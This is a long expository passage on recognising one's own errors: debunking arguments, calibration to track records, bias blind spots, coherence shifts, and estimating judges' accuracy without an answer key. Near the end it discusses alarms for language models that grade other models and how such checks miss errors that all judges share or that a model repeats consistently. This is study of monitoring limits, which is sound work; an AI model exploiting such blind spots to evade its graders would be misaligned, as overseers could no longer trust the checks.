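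One objection is that people can recognise a bad method without knowing anything about the right answer. For example, someone who draws one of 45 names from a hat to find out who was the nineteenth American president has about a 2 percent chance of being right. Vavova answers that we do know something relevant, namely that the draw has no connection with who held the office. Street would have to show that natural selection and moral truth are similarly unconnected, which Vavova thinks again requires moral assumptions.

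Street also argues that, because infinitely many value systems are coherent, it would be striking if one's own happened to be correct. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, points out that the same could be said of all our beliefs, since infinitely many mistaken states of belief are also coherent and stable. She concludes that this is the old sceptical challenge, and that evolution adds nothing to it. We also cannot work out the probability of having a wrong system from the number of possible systems without assuming something about how likely each one is.

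Her reply succeeds against the claim that evolution gives us evidence that all our moral beliefs are wrong, but she does not claim to have shown that they are right. Someone whose values were coherent but badly mistaken could go through the same dilemma and also conclude that they had no evidence of error. Arguments from origins are more useful against particular beliefs. A person who already believes in equality can learn that distrust of strangers has an evolutionary explanation and become more suspicious of their own distrust. But someone who sees nothing wrong with discrimination could accept the same explanation without seeing their distrust as a bias.

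### Correcting confidence with a track record

Vavova's principle does not specify how far to lower one's confidence. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has proposed an exact rule for people who know how reliable they are. Suppose a person has credence *x* in a claim *q*, and learns that when they have credence *x* in such a claim, the objective probability that it is true is *y*. They should then change their credence to *y*:

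P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*,

where P is the person's credence and PR the objective probability. For example, a witness is 95 percent sure that the man she saw leaving a shop was her neighbour. She then learns that witnesses who are this sure, after a similar glimpse in similar light, are right 70 percent of the time. By Roush's rule, her credence should become 0.70. She does not need to know what went wrong in her own case, or whether anything did.

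The rule is most useful to someone who formed the judgement without the record. Dawid's daily forecaster already knew the record, so he could not recalibrate without becoming incoherent.

The record has to come from cases in which something other than the person's judgement settled the answer. Researchers who stage a theft can count how many witnesses identify the thief correctly, because they know who played the thief. A judge could check a hundred of her old moral judgements, but she would have to score them by her present moral views. If her old and new views had the same bias, she would score herself highly and, following Roush's rule, keep her confidence high.

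She could instead learn something about her general overconfidence from her record on questions with known answers, such as whether defendants she released went on to reoffend. But someone can predict behaviour well and still have poor moral judgement, so the record might not apply to her moral judgements. She would need some reason beyond the record to think that the two kinds of judgement are about equally reliable.

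### Seeing bias in other people

Without a track record, people often try to judge their own bias by looking inward. In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross published three surveys that described common biases and asked people how much they showed each one. Depending on the survey, people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their seminar classmates or other travellers at an airport. Some of them were presumably right, but most members of a group can be much less biased than its average only if a few are very biased.

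In a follow-up study, students compared themselves with their peers on personal qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that people tend to do this, and asked how accurate the ratings had been. Only 24 percent of those who had rated themselves above average admitted that they had probably been too generous. Another 63 percent said their ratings were objective, and 13 percent thought they had been too modest.

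Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by searching their thoughts for signs of bias. They usually find none, because biases mostly leave no trace in conscious thought. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among stockings laid out in a row. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end about four times as often as those at the left. When asked why, they mentioned the knit, the weave or the workmanship.

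Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested whether intelligence helps people see their own biases. They described classic errors of judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, to 482 undergraduates and asked how prone they and other students were to each. The students also took tests of cognitive ability and did tasks that revealed whether they made the errors. Most thought other students were more prone to the errors than they were, and students with higher ability showed, if anything, a slightly larger gap. Students who showed no gap were no better at avoiding the errors. The last result suggests that people can admit to being as biased as everyone else and still not know where their own biases are.

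### Evidence that moves to fit the verdict

People can also become more consistent by changing how they read the evidence. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon showed this in 1999 with a libel case in which a software company sued an investor who had posted a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. The case depended on several disputed points, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper, whose publisher can be sued, or more like a telephone network. Students first rated arguments on each point separately, before they knew about the case. They later read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again.

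At first, a student's opinion on one point was a poor predictor of their opinion on the others. After the verdict, students tended to side with whichever party they favoured, Quest or the investor, on point after point. Holyoak and Simon called this change a *coherence shift*. It began while students were only leaning towards a verdict, so they were not just justifying a decision they had already made. When the researchers changed the description of the investor's character and motives, students also changed their ratings of unrelated points.

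Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read (2004) found similar shifts with an ambiguous criminal case about a theft from an employer. As people moved towards a verdict, they judged the separate pieces of evidence more favourable to that verdict.

Suppose a juror starts with even odds and six pieces of evidence that favour neither side. A remark about the defendant's character makes the juror lean slightly towards guilt, and because of this the juror sees each piece as 1.5 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. If the juror treats the pieces as independent, the odds of guilt are multiplied by 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11.4, and the probability of guilt rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The six pieces agree because one leaning has influenced how the juror reads them all, much as the witnesses agreed because they copied the first one's accusation. The juror, however, has no record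 of this influence.

Holyoak and Simon explained the shifts with ECHO, the same model that Poston used to defend the idea that coherence can support a belief. In the model, evidence and conclusions affect each other and adjust until they fit. This can be sensible when strong evidence makes one doubtful report less credible, but it is dangerous when the person later counts the resulting agreement as further evidence for the conclusion.

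Judging premises before working out what they imply, the precaution that followed from Birge's account of the speed of light, would help here too. If the students in Holyoak and Simon's experiments had kept their first ratings in front of them, they could have seen how much their ratings had changed. They would still have had to decide which ratings were better, since reading the whole case might also have taught them something.

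### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Inconsistent probabilities always include some error, and the size of that error can be calculated. Checking for consistency can therefore reveal mistakes, even if people can also reach consistency by adjusting their evidence.

The person with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can reach the nearest coherent credences, 0.6 and 0.4, by subtracting 0.1 from each. If it rains, this correction lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties from 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it stays dry, the sum falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The reduction is 0.02 either way, which is the squared distance the credences moved, 0.1² + 0.1². By Pythagoras's theorem, the total penalty in this case always splits into a part due to inconsistency and a part that remains after the person becomes consistent. The table shows this split for three people on a day when it rains.

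| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Total penalty | Part due to inconsistency | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |

A person can calculate the fourth column without knowing the weather, but needs to know the weather to calculate the fifth. Inconsistency accounts for about 6 percent of the first person's penalty. The third person has the largest penalty despite being perfectly consistent.

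Consistency may still be a useful sign of other things, such as how carefully a person thinks or how much they know. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013) tested this by asking people for the probabilities of several logically related claims, such as a claim and its negation. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then averaged them across the group, giving more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. In two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30 percent over a simple average. That is a large gain for a method that needs no answer key, but about 70 percent of the error remained even in the best case.

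David Mandel, Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tried a related method on the judgements of 50 intelligence analysts. The task included enough statistics to work out the correct probabilities, so the researchers could measure the analysts' errors exactly. Making each analyst's answers coherent and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61 percent. Only part of this improvement came from making the answers coherent, because averaging also removes errors that differ from person to person.

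Researchers have also used consistency to pick out good forecasters in advance. On Emily Ho's Coherence Forecasting Scale, people give sets of linked probabilities and are scored on how well these fit together, so they can take the test before the outcomes of their forecasts are known. But even a correlation of 0.5 between this score and later accuracy, which would be high for a psychological test, would leave three quarters of the variation in accuracy between people unexplained. An error that everyone makes to the same degree does not contribute to that variation, so the correlation could be perfect even if every forecaster shared a large bias.

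In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed research on people who break rules of consistency and found little evidence that doing so makes them less accurate, poorer or less happy. They recommend judging people by how well their decisions work in the world. Much of the research they discuss concerns choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so it does not contradict Karvetski's findings about probabilities. These results suggest that inconsistency is worth correcting where it can be measured, but that most possible errors remain unchecked even when a set of answers is consistent.

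### Reflecting alone and in company

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith is harsher about reflection in general, writing that it usually results in "little more than a ratification of the beliefs held prior to reflective evaluation" (quoted in Nagel, 2024, *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*). In his view, people become more confident but no more accurate. They feel that they have given their beliefs an extra check, when they have mostly invented reasons they never had.

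Ambardekar finds two arguments in Kornblith's case. One is that people cannot improve their beliefs by reflection unless they know why they hold them, and experiments like the one with the stockings show that they often don't. Ambardekar denies that they need to know this. He imagines a detective who suspects a butler out of prejudice without realising it. If the detective examines his motives, he will probably invent respectable ones. But he could instead re-examine all the evidence, notice that the butler's employer planted some of it, and correct his mistake without discovering the prejudice.

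This shows that people can remove the effects of a bias they haven't found, which is all Ambardekar claims for the case. It does not show how often they succeed. The experiments on coherence shifts give some reason for pessimism, since a detective who already suspects the butler is likely to read ambiguous evidence as pointing to him. The planted evidence helped because it was hard to explain if the butler was guilty.

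Kornblith also argues that reflection rarely changes people's minds for the better, because they look for support for what they already believe and examine opposing evidence more strictly. Ambardekar is willing to accept this for people who reflect alone, but argues that Kornblith overlooks reflection with others, in which people have to answer objections they would not have raised themselves. People are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. In a 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, and the researchers later presented some of these arguments as someone else's. More than half of the participants who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

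Groups also do far better than individuals on some logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose A alone, or A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students working alone and 75 percent of groups solved a version of this puzzle. Nagel notes that groups can improve even when their members begin by arguing over two wrong answers.

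She thinks reflection developed mainly for such exchanges. People who spell out their reasons step by step may not find their own mistakes, but they give others a chance to find them. Someone who reached a belief by sound steps can often remember and repeat those steps, while someone who guessed has none and tends to build an argument that leads to the guess.

Nagel illustrates the difference with GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. She asked it how many pizzas a school tournament needed. When it worked through the problem in steps, it reached the correct answer, 39, and then described those steps accurately. When she made it answer in a single sentence, it gave 61. Asked to explain that answer, it made a series of new errors and changed its answer to 64, which was even further from the correct one.

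The evidence for groups is strongest on puzzles whose answer people can recognise once somebody explains it, such as why the 7 matters. Moral questions rarely have such answers. For these, Ambardekar relies on history, citing the decades of pamphlets, meetings and parliamentary debates that helped persuade Britain to abolish slavery in its colonies. He acknowledges that vigorous debate in the United States did not prevent a civil war over the same issue. He also reports that moderate differences of opinion seem to help discussion, while very deep ones can make people more entrenched.

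Discussion also needs somebody who disagrees. Nagel excludes groups sorted by attitude, because their members pile up arguments for their own side. She also says that people may legitimately become more confident when an audience raises no objections to their reasoning. That is reasonable if the audience could have noticed a mistake. But if everyone present grew up with the same prejudice, they may not object to an argument that depends on it, and the speaker cannot tell whether they are silent because the argument is sound or because they share the prejudice.

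## Can accuracy be measured without an answer key?

When several people separately answer a long list of questions, a statistician can estimate how accurate each person is by comparing how often different pairs agree, without knowing any of the correct answers. The estimates are reliable only if the people make their mistakes independently.

### Three judges and no answers

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is yes for half of them. Each judge is equally likely to err in either direction, and their errors are conditionally independent. If *p* is a judge's accuracy, let *c* = 2*p* − 1, so that *c* is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate

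*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = (1 + *c*₁*c*₂)/2.

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of *c* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Judges 1 and 2 then agree on 74 percent of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent.

Someone who knows only these three rates can work backwards. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives *c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24. Then

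*c*₁² = (*c*₁*c*₂)(*c*₁*c*₃)/(*c*₂*c*₃) = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64,

so *c*₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

But *c*₁ could also be −0.8, since its square is the same. The accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and these three judges, who are usually wrong, would agree exactly as often as the three good ones. Asking more questions would not distinguish the two cases. We therefore have to assume that at least one particular judge does better than chance, much as Lewis's witnesses needed some credibility before their agreement could count. The calculation also needs a third judge, because two judges who agree 74 percent of the time could have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, or of 1 and 0.74.

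### Tests, X-rays and classifiers

Doctors often lack an answer key, because the procedure that would settle a diagnosis may be dangerous or expensive. Medical tests rarely err equally in both directions, so each test has two unknown error rates, one for false positives and one for false negatives. The share of patients who have the disease is also unknown. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent figures in the data.

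| Number of observers | Unknowns | Independent figures in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. By the model's estimates, the readers missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the real cases, which makes the second reader look the least accurate. Walter and Irwig point out that the results also fit another explanation, in which the first and third readers made the same mistakes. With only three observers, fitting the model uses all the data, so none is left to test which explanation is right.

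Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated error rates with only two tests by applying them to two groups of people. If the disease is more common in one group, but each test's error rates are the same in both, there are six unknowns and six figures from which to estimate them. They used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of cases and the tine test 3.1 percent. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

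The match is impressive, but it covers only the missed cases. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of these tests measure a reaction in the skin of the arm. A healthy person whose skin reacted to both would look like a real case, and testing patients known to be ill could not reveal such errors.

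*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), published a few years before Philip Dawid's theorem about forecasters, gives a method for estimating raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers. It works with any number of rating categories, and the paper tries it on five anaesthetists who had rated patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess about each patient, such as the majority rating, and estimates each anaesthetist's error rates from these guesses. It then revises the guesses by giving more weight to the anaesthetists who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Like the formal model of reflective equilibrium, the procedure never compares its result with the truth.

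Computer scientists later applied the idea to software. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested it on a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as cities and fruit. One of its classifiers (programs that assign labels) might label a phrase based on its ending, such as "burgh", while another uses the words before it, such as "mayor of". The estimated accuracies came within a few percentage points of the true ones.

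Platanios and colleagues also tried to drop the assumption of independence. *N* classifiers have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, including the rate at which each possible group errs together. But there are only 2ᴺ − *N* − 1 agreement rates, so the equations are always at least *N* short, and infinitely many solutions fit. They choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the data allow. This is a sensible default when the classifiers use different information, but the data do not show that it is correct.

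### When the judges share a blind spot

Now suppose the three judges are all wrong on the same fifth of the questions and keep their old accuracies on the rest. Judge 1's true accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The judges always agree on the questions they all get wrong, so judges 1 and 2 now agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.792, or 79.2 percent, of the questions. The other two agreement rates rise to 72.8 and 69.6 percent. Applying the same formula to these rates gives the estimates in the last row.

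| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| True accuracy with the blind spot | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The judges have become much worse, but their estimated accuracies have gone up, and the data contain no sign of the fault. Whenever the three judges are not unanimous, exactly one pair agrees, so the three agreement rates determine how often each judge is the odd one out. Three independent judges with the estimated accuracies would produce all of these frequencies exactly. Platanios and colleagues recommend choosing the solution with the least dependent errors, but that would not help here, because the solution with fully independent errors is wrong.

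*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) proves that, when classifiers make independent errors, the error of one method for estimating accuracy without an answer key shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of questions *n* grows. When the classifiers share a blind spot, more questions reduce the scatter of the estimates but not their bias, as with the ten scales.

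There is one numerical trace. In the original example *c*₁² was 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, but now it is about 0.679, whose square root is not a fraction. A judge's accuracy on a finite test has to be a fraction, because it is one whole number divided by another. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) treats such an unresolved square root as a sign that the judges' errors were not independent. The logic is sound, but on any actual test even judges with independent habits will share slightly more or fewer mistakes than expected, so the sign will appear almost every time, whether or not there is a blind spot.

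Researchers have sometimes had the true answers and could see how far off such estimates were. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes two cases. In one, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment. In the other, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three ways about failing or nearly failing grades, and the researchers had the university's records.

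| | Cases actually missed | Cases missed, by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 34% | 16% |
| Hearing test 2 | 38% | 24% |
| Hearing test 3 | 25% | 10% |
| "Did you ever receive a D or F?" | 26% | 2% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 59% | 45% |
| "What was your worst grade?" | 25% | 1% |

A quarter of the graduates with a D or an F did not report it when asked directly, but the model's estimate was 2 percent. Presumably many of those who had forgotten or hidden a bad grade also failed to report it on the other questions, so their answers agreed.

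Spencer explains the pattern with a 1988 result by John Uebersax. The model divides people into the two groups that best explain their answers, then counts any answer that doesn't match a person's group as an error. If the answers depend on the truth only through these groups, and no test is worse than chance at detecting the groups, the model's error rates cannot exceed the true ones. The hearing data came from Pepe and Janes. They derived the formulas for three tests in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) and concluded that the estimates have no basis when the tests' errors are not independent.

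Other researchers have applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. They estimated that judges failed to convict about 1 percent of guilty defendants and juries about 19 percent. But the judge and jury in each trial heard the same evidence, so a convincing but mistaken witness could have misled both. Spencer adds that the right answer is unclear when a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it.

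### What a fourth judge can reveal

With four judges there are six pairs but still only four accuracies to estimate, so the data can contradict the model. Write *d*₁₂ for twice the agreement rate of judges 1 and 2, minus 1, and likewise for the other pairs. If errors are independent, *d*₁₂ = *c*₁*c*₂, and therefore

*d*₁₂*d*₃₄ = *d*₁₃*d*₂₄ = *d*₁₄*d*₂₃,

because each product equals *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*c*₄.

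Suppose a fourth judge, who is right 80 percent of the time and does not share the blind spot, joins the three who do. The three products are then 0.042, 0.077 and 0.103, which no group of independent judges could produce in the long run. If the fourth judge instead shares the blind spot and is right on 60 percent of the other questions, the products are 0.154, 0.135 and 0.129. These are closer together, but the problem would still show up with enough questions.

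If the fourth judge tosses a coin, every product is zero and comparing them reveals nothing. The warning is also weak if all four judges share the blind spot and are equally accurate on the remaining questions. When each is right on 80 percent of those, the three products are equal, and only the way the votes divide reveals the fault. The judges split two against two on 12.3 percent of the questions, while the model fitted to their agreement rates predicts 9.8 percent. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone would typically move the observed figure by about 2 percentage points, so the difference would be easy to miss.

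Some shared errors go undetected no matter how many judges there are. Suppose everyone learned from one textbook that is wrong about a fifth of the questions, and each judge gives the textbook's answer apart from occasional independent slips. A thousand such judges would fit the model perfectly, but the method would measure how often each judge follows the textbook. A judge who does so 90 percent of the time would receive an estimated accuracy of 0.9 despite being right only 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

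Even when the data contradict the model, they may not show which judges share their mistakes. Suppose that among four judges, judges 1 and 2 agree on 80 percent of the questions and every other pair agrees on 68 percent. Perhaps all four are 80 percent accurate, and judges 1 and 2 share some of their mistakes. Or perhaps judges 1 and 2 are 89 percent accurate and make mistakes independently, while judges 3 and 4 are 73 percent accurate and share some of theirs. Both explanations predict exactly the same frequency for every combination of answers.

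Simulations suggest that this is a serious problem in medicine too, where the two error rates of a test differ. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) used 504,000 simulated sets of results for four tests, two of which shared errors. The usual checks identified the correct pair 10 to 12 percent of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 50 to 65 percent of the time. They detected a problem with the model as a whole in 65 to 74 percent of cases. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) had already found that such checks often miss shared errors in studies of ordinary size.

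A more flexible model can allow for shared errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved the estimates substantially when the researchers specified which tests were related. When the relationships had to be inferred, the model did reasonably well in simple cases and poorly in complex ones. Comparing several models is not a safe substitute for knowing which tests are related. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, warns that estimates can be unreliable even when different models agree on them.

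The most effective remedy is to find out the truth for some of the cases. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that rival models of shared error are usually almost impossible to tell apart. But once researchers had verified even a small percentage of the cases, their estimates hardly depended on which model they chose.

### Asking people to predict one another's answers

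People usually have some idea of what others will say, which their own answers do not capture. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Most people in one study wrongly answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore lost the vote but got a larger share than people had predicted.

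Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone cannot always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. One of their examples asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Two thirds of people would say yes if it is not the capital, and 20 out of 21 would say yes if it is. Everyone knows these figures, starts with odds of 7 to 5 that it is the capital, and uses Bayes' theorem to update on their own answer. Someone who answers yes is therefore 2/3 confident and expects a yes vote of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. Prelec and colleagues then construct a second question, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with different starting odds and voting rates. It produces the same votes and confidence, although Columbia is the capital and Philadelphia is not.

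| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. In tests on 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but 14 percent for general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, the rule made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

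The artworks show how a majority can be less accurate than its members. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. The average professional had about a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only about 10 percent of the time. This caution is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts it again for every voter who shares it. The surprisingly popular rule in effect needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive.

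The rule works in theory if people know how opinion would divide in each possible situation, and if the true answer gets more votes than it would if it were false. Real people can fail to meet the first condition. Suppose 10 percent of a population believe a false rumour. The other 90 percent rarely meet believers and estimate that 2 percent of people believe it, while the believers estimate 15 percent. The average prediction is 3.3 percent, below the actual 10 percent, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

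A shared bias violates the second condition. If people would give the same answer whether or not it was true, neither their votes nor accurate predictions of those votes carry any information about the truth. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the best answer given the evidence people have, which may mislead them. They also recommend the rule for questions nobody can verify, such as artistic merit. It may well do better than a vote there, but nobody can check whether opinion depends on the truth in the way the rule requires.

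Prelec's earlier *Bayesian truth serum* uses the same two questions to reward honesty. It scores each prediction for accuracy, and each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the vote to its predicted share. If we use simple averages of the predictions in the Philadelphia example, "no" receives ln(0.333/0.190) ≈ 0.56 and "yes" receives ln(0.667/0.810) ≈ −0.19.

People do not know these scores when they answer, and each expects to do best by being honest. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital expects an average score of 0.01 for saying yes and −0.58 for saying no. Someone who believes it is not expects 0.28 for no and −0.14 for yes. Their expectations differ because people who share the same background information treat their own opinion as a sign that it is more common than others think. The scores therefore encourage honesty, but an honest mistake also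 earns a high score if it is more common than expected.

### New data without labels

Engineers often know how accurate a system was on old data and want to estimate its accuracy on new data that has no answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) proves that no method can do this in every situation, even with unlimited data of both kinds.

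Suppose a program diagnoses an illness whenever it detects a shadow on a scan. At the first hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients were ill. The program detected shadows in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones, so it was right 800 times. At a second hospital, it detects shadows in 360 of 1,000 patients, and nobody knows who is ill. The number of correct diagnoses depends on why there are fewer shadows.

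| Assumption about the second hospital | Patients who are ill | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a given scan result are ill as often as before | 350 | 830 |
| Ill and healthy patients have shadows as often as before, but fewer patients are ill | 100 | 720 |

Both assumptions predict exactly 360 shadows, so we cannot tell from the scans which is right. A method that gives the correct estimate under one assumption will give the wrong one under the other. If we assume nothing, the program could be right about every patient or about none.

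In general, we can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without an answer key only if our assumptions and the data together determine how the right answers depend on the inputs. Anyone who knew this relationship could also build the best possible classifier, so measuring accuracy without the answers is, in general, as hard as finding them.

Garg and colleagues nonetheless offer a practical method. Suppose a classifier was right on 80 percent of the old cases, and gave a confidence of at least 0.7 on 80 percent of them. If only 65 percent of the new cases reach that level of confidence, the method estimates an accuracy of 65 percent. In experiments with images and text, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method works when the classifier becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. If the classifier is confident but wrong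 on a new kind of case, the estimate will be too high.

### Alarms that need no answers

Proving that some judge is inaccurate is easier than estimating how accurate each one is. If two judges mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree about 30 of them, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement. At least one of them has therefore made 15 or more mistakes and is at most 85 percent accurate. This conclusion doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent or the judges to be better than chance.

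*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm for language models that grade the work of other models. The user states how accurate the judges must be. A program checks every possible count of right answers of each kind and raises the alarm if none would allow all the judges to meet the requirement. If the alarm is implemented correctly and the questions have right answers, it is never false, though it does not show which judge is at fault.

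Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. He reports that GPT-4 and the panel could not both have been more than 50 percent accurate on each of the three verdicts, but his published counts show that they could have been. If the panel was always right, GPT-4 was right on 3 of the 4 comparisons where the first answer was better, 10 of the 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties. The alarm would be justified if the requirement were 70 percent on each verdict.

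Logical relations between questions offer another way to catch errors. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some categories exclude one another. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as a fruit, and nothing can be both, at least one of them is wrong. Such rules can reveal errors even when all the classifiers for each category agree, but the rules have to be right.

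All these alarms depend on a conflict, and Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that his cannot warn users when every judge agrees with a mistaken answer key. Asking one model the same question many times does little to produce one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) analyses 52,500 judgements from seven language models, which rated each item ten times under each set of instructions. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, ten ratings are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A standard model that treated the ratings as independent gave biased estimates.

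Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions in one collection, and that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer almost every time. This overlap in errors is slightly larger than the one that made the three-judge calculation wrong.

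## What have language models shown about consistent errors?

Researchers can count the coherent errors that language models make. They can ask a model the same question many times, each time without access to its earlier answers, and check the answers against a key. This shows how often a wrong answer passes a consistency test, which nobody can measure for a person's moral views.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

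A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answers to a question can vary. *Semantic entropy* uses this variation to detect errors. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023 and developed it with Jannik Kossen in a 2024 article in *Nature*. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the program asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. The entropy is 1.03, a sign that the model may be guessing. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers are the same, whether they are Canberra or Sydney.

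*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's developers acknowledged this weakness but that nobody had measured how much it mattered. Tan and colleagues first record the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more with some randomness. The error is *self-consistent* if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. This definition is strict. If each random answer independently has a 90 percent chance of repeating the error, all 15 will repeat it only about 21 percent of the time.

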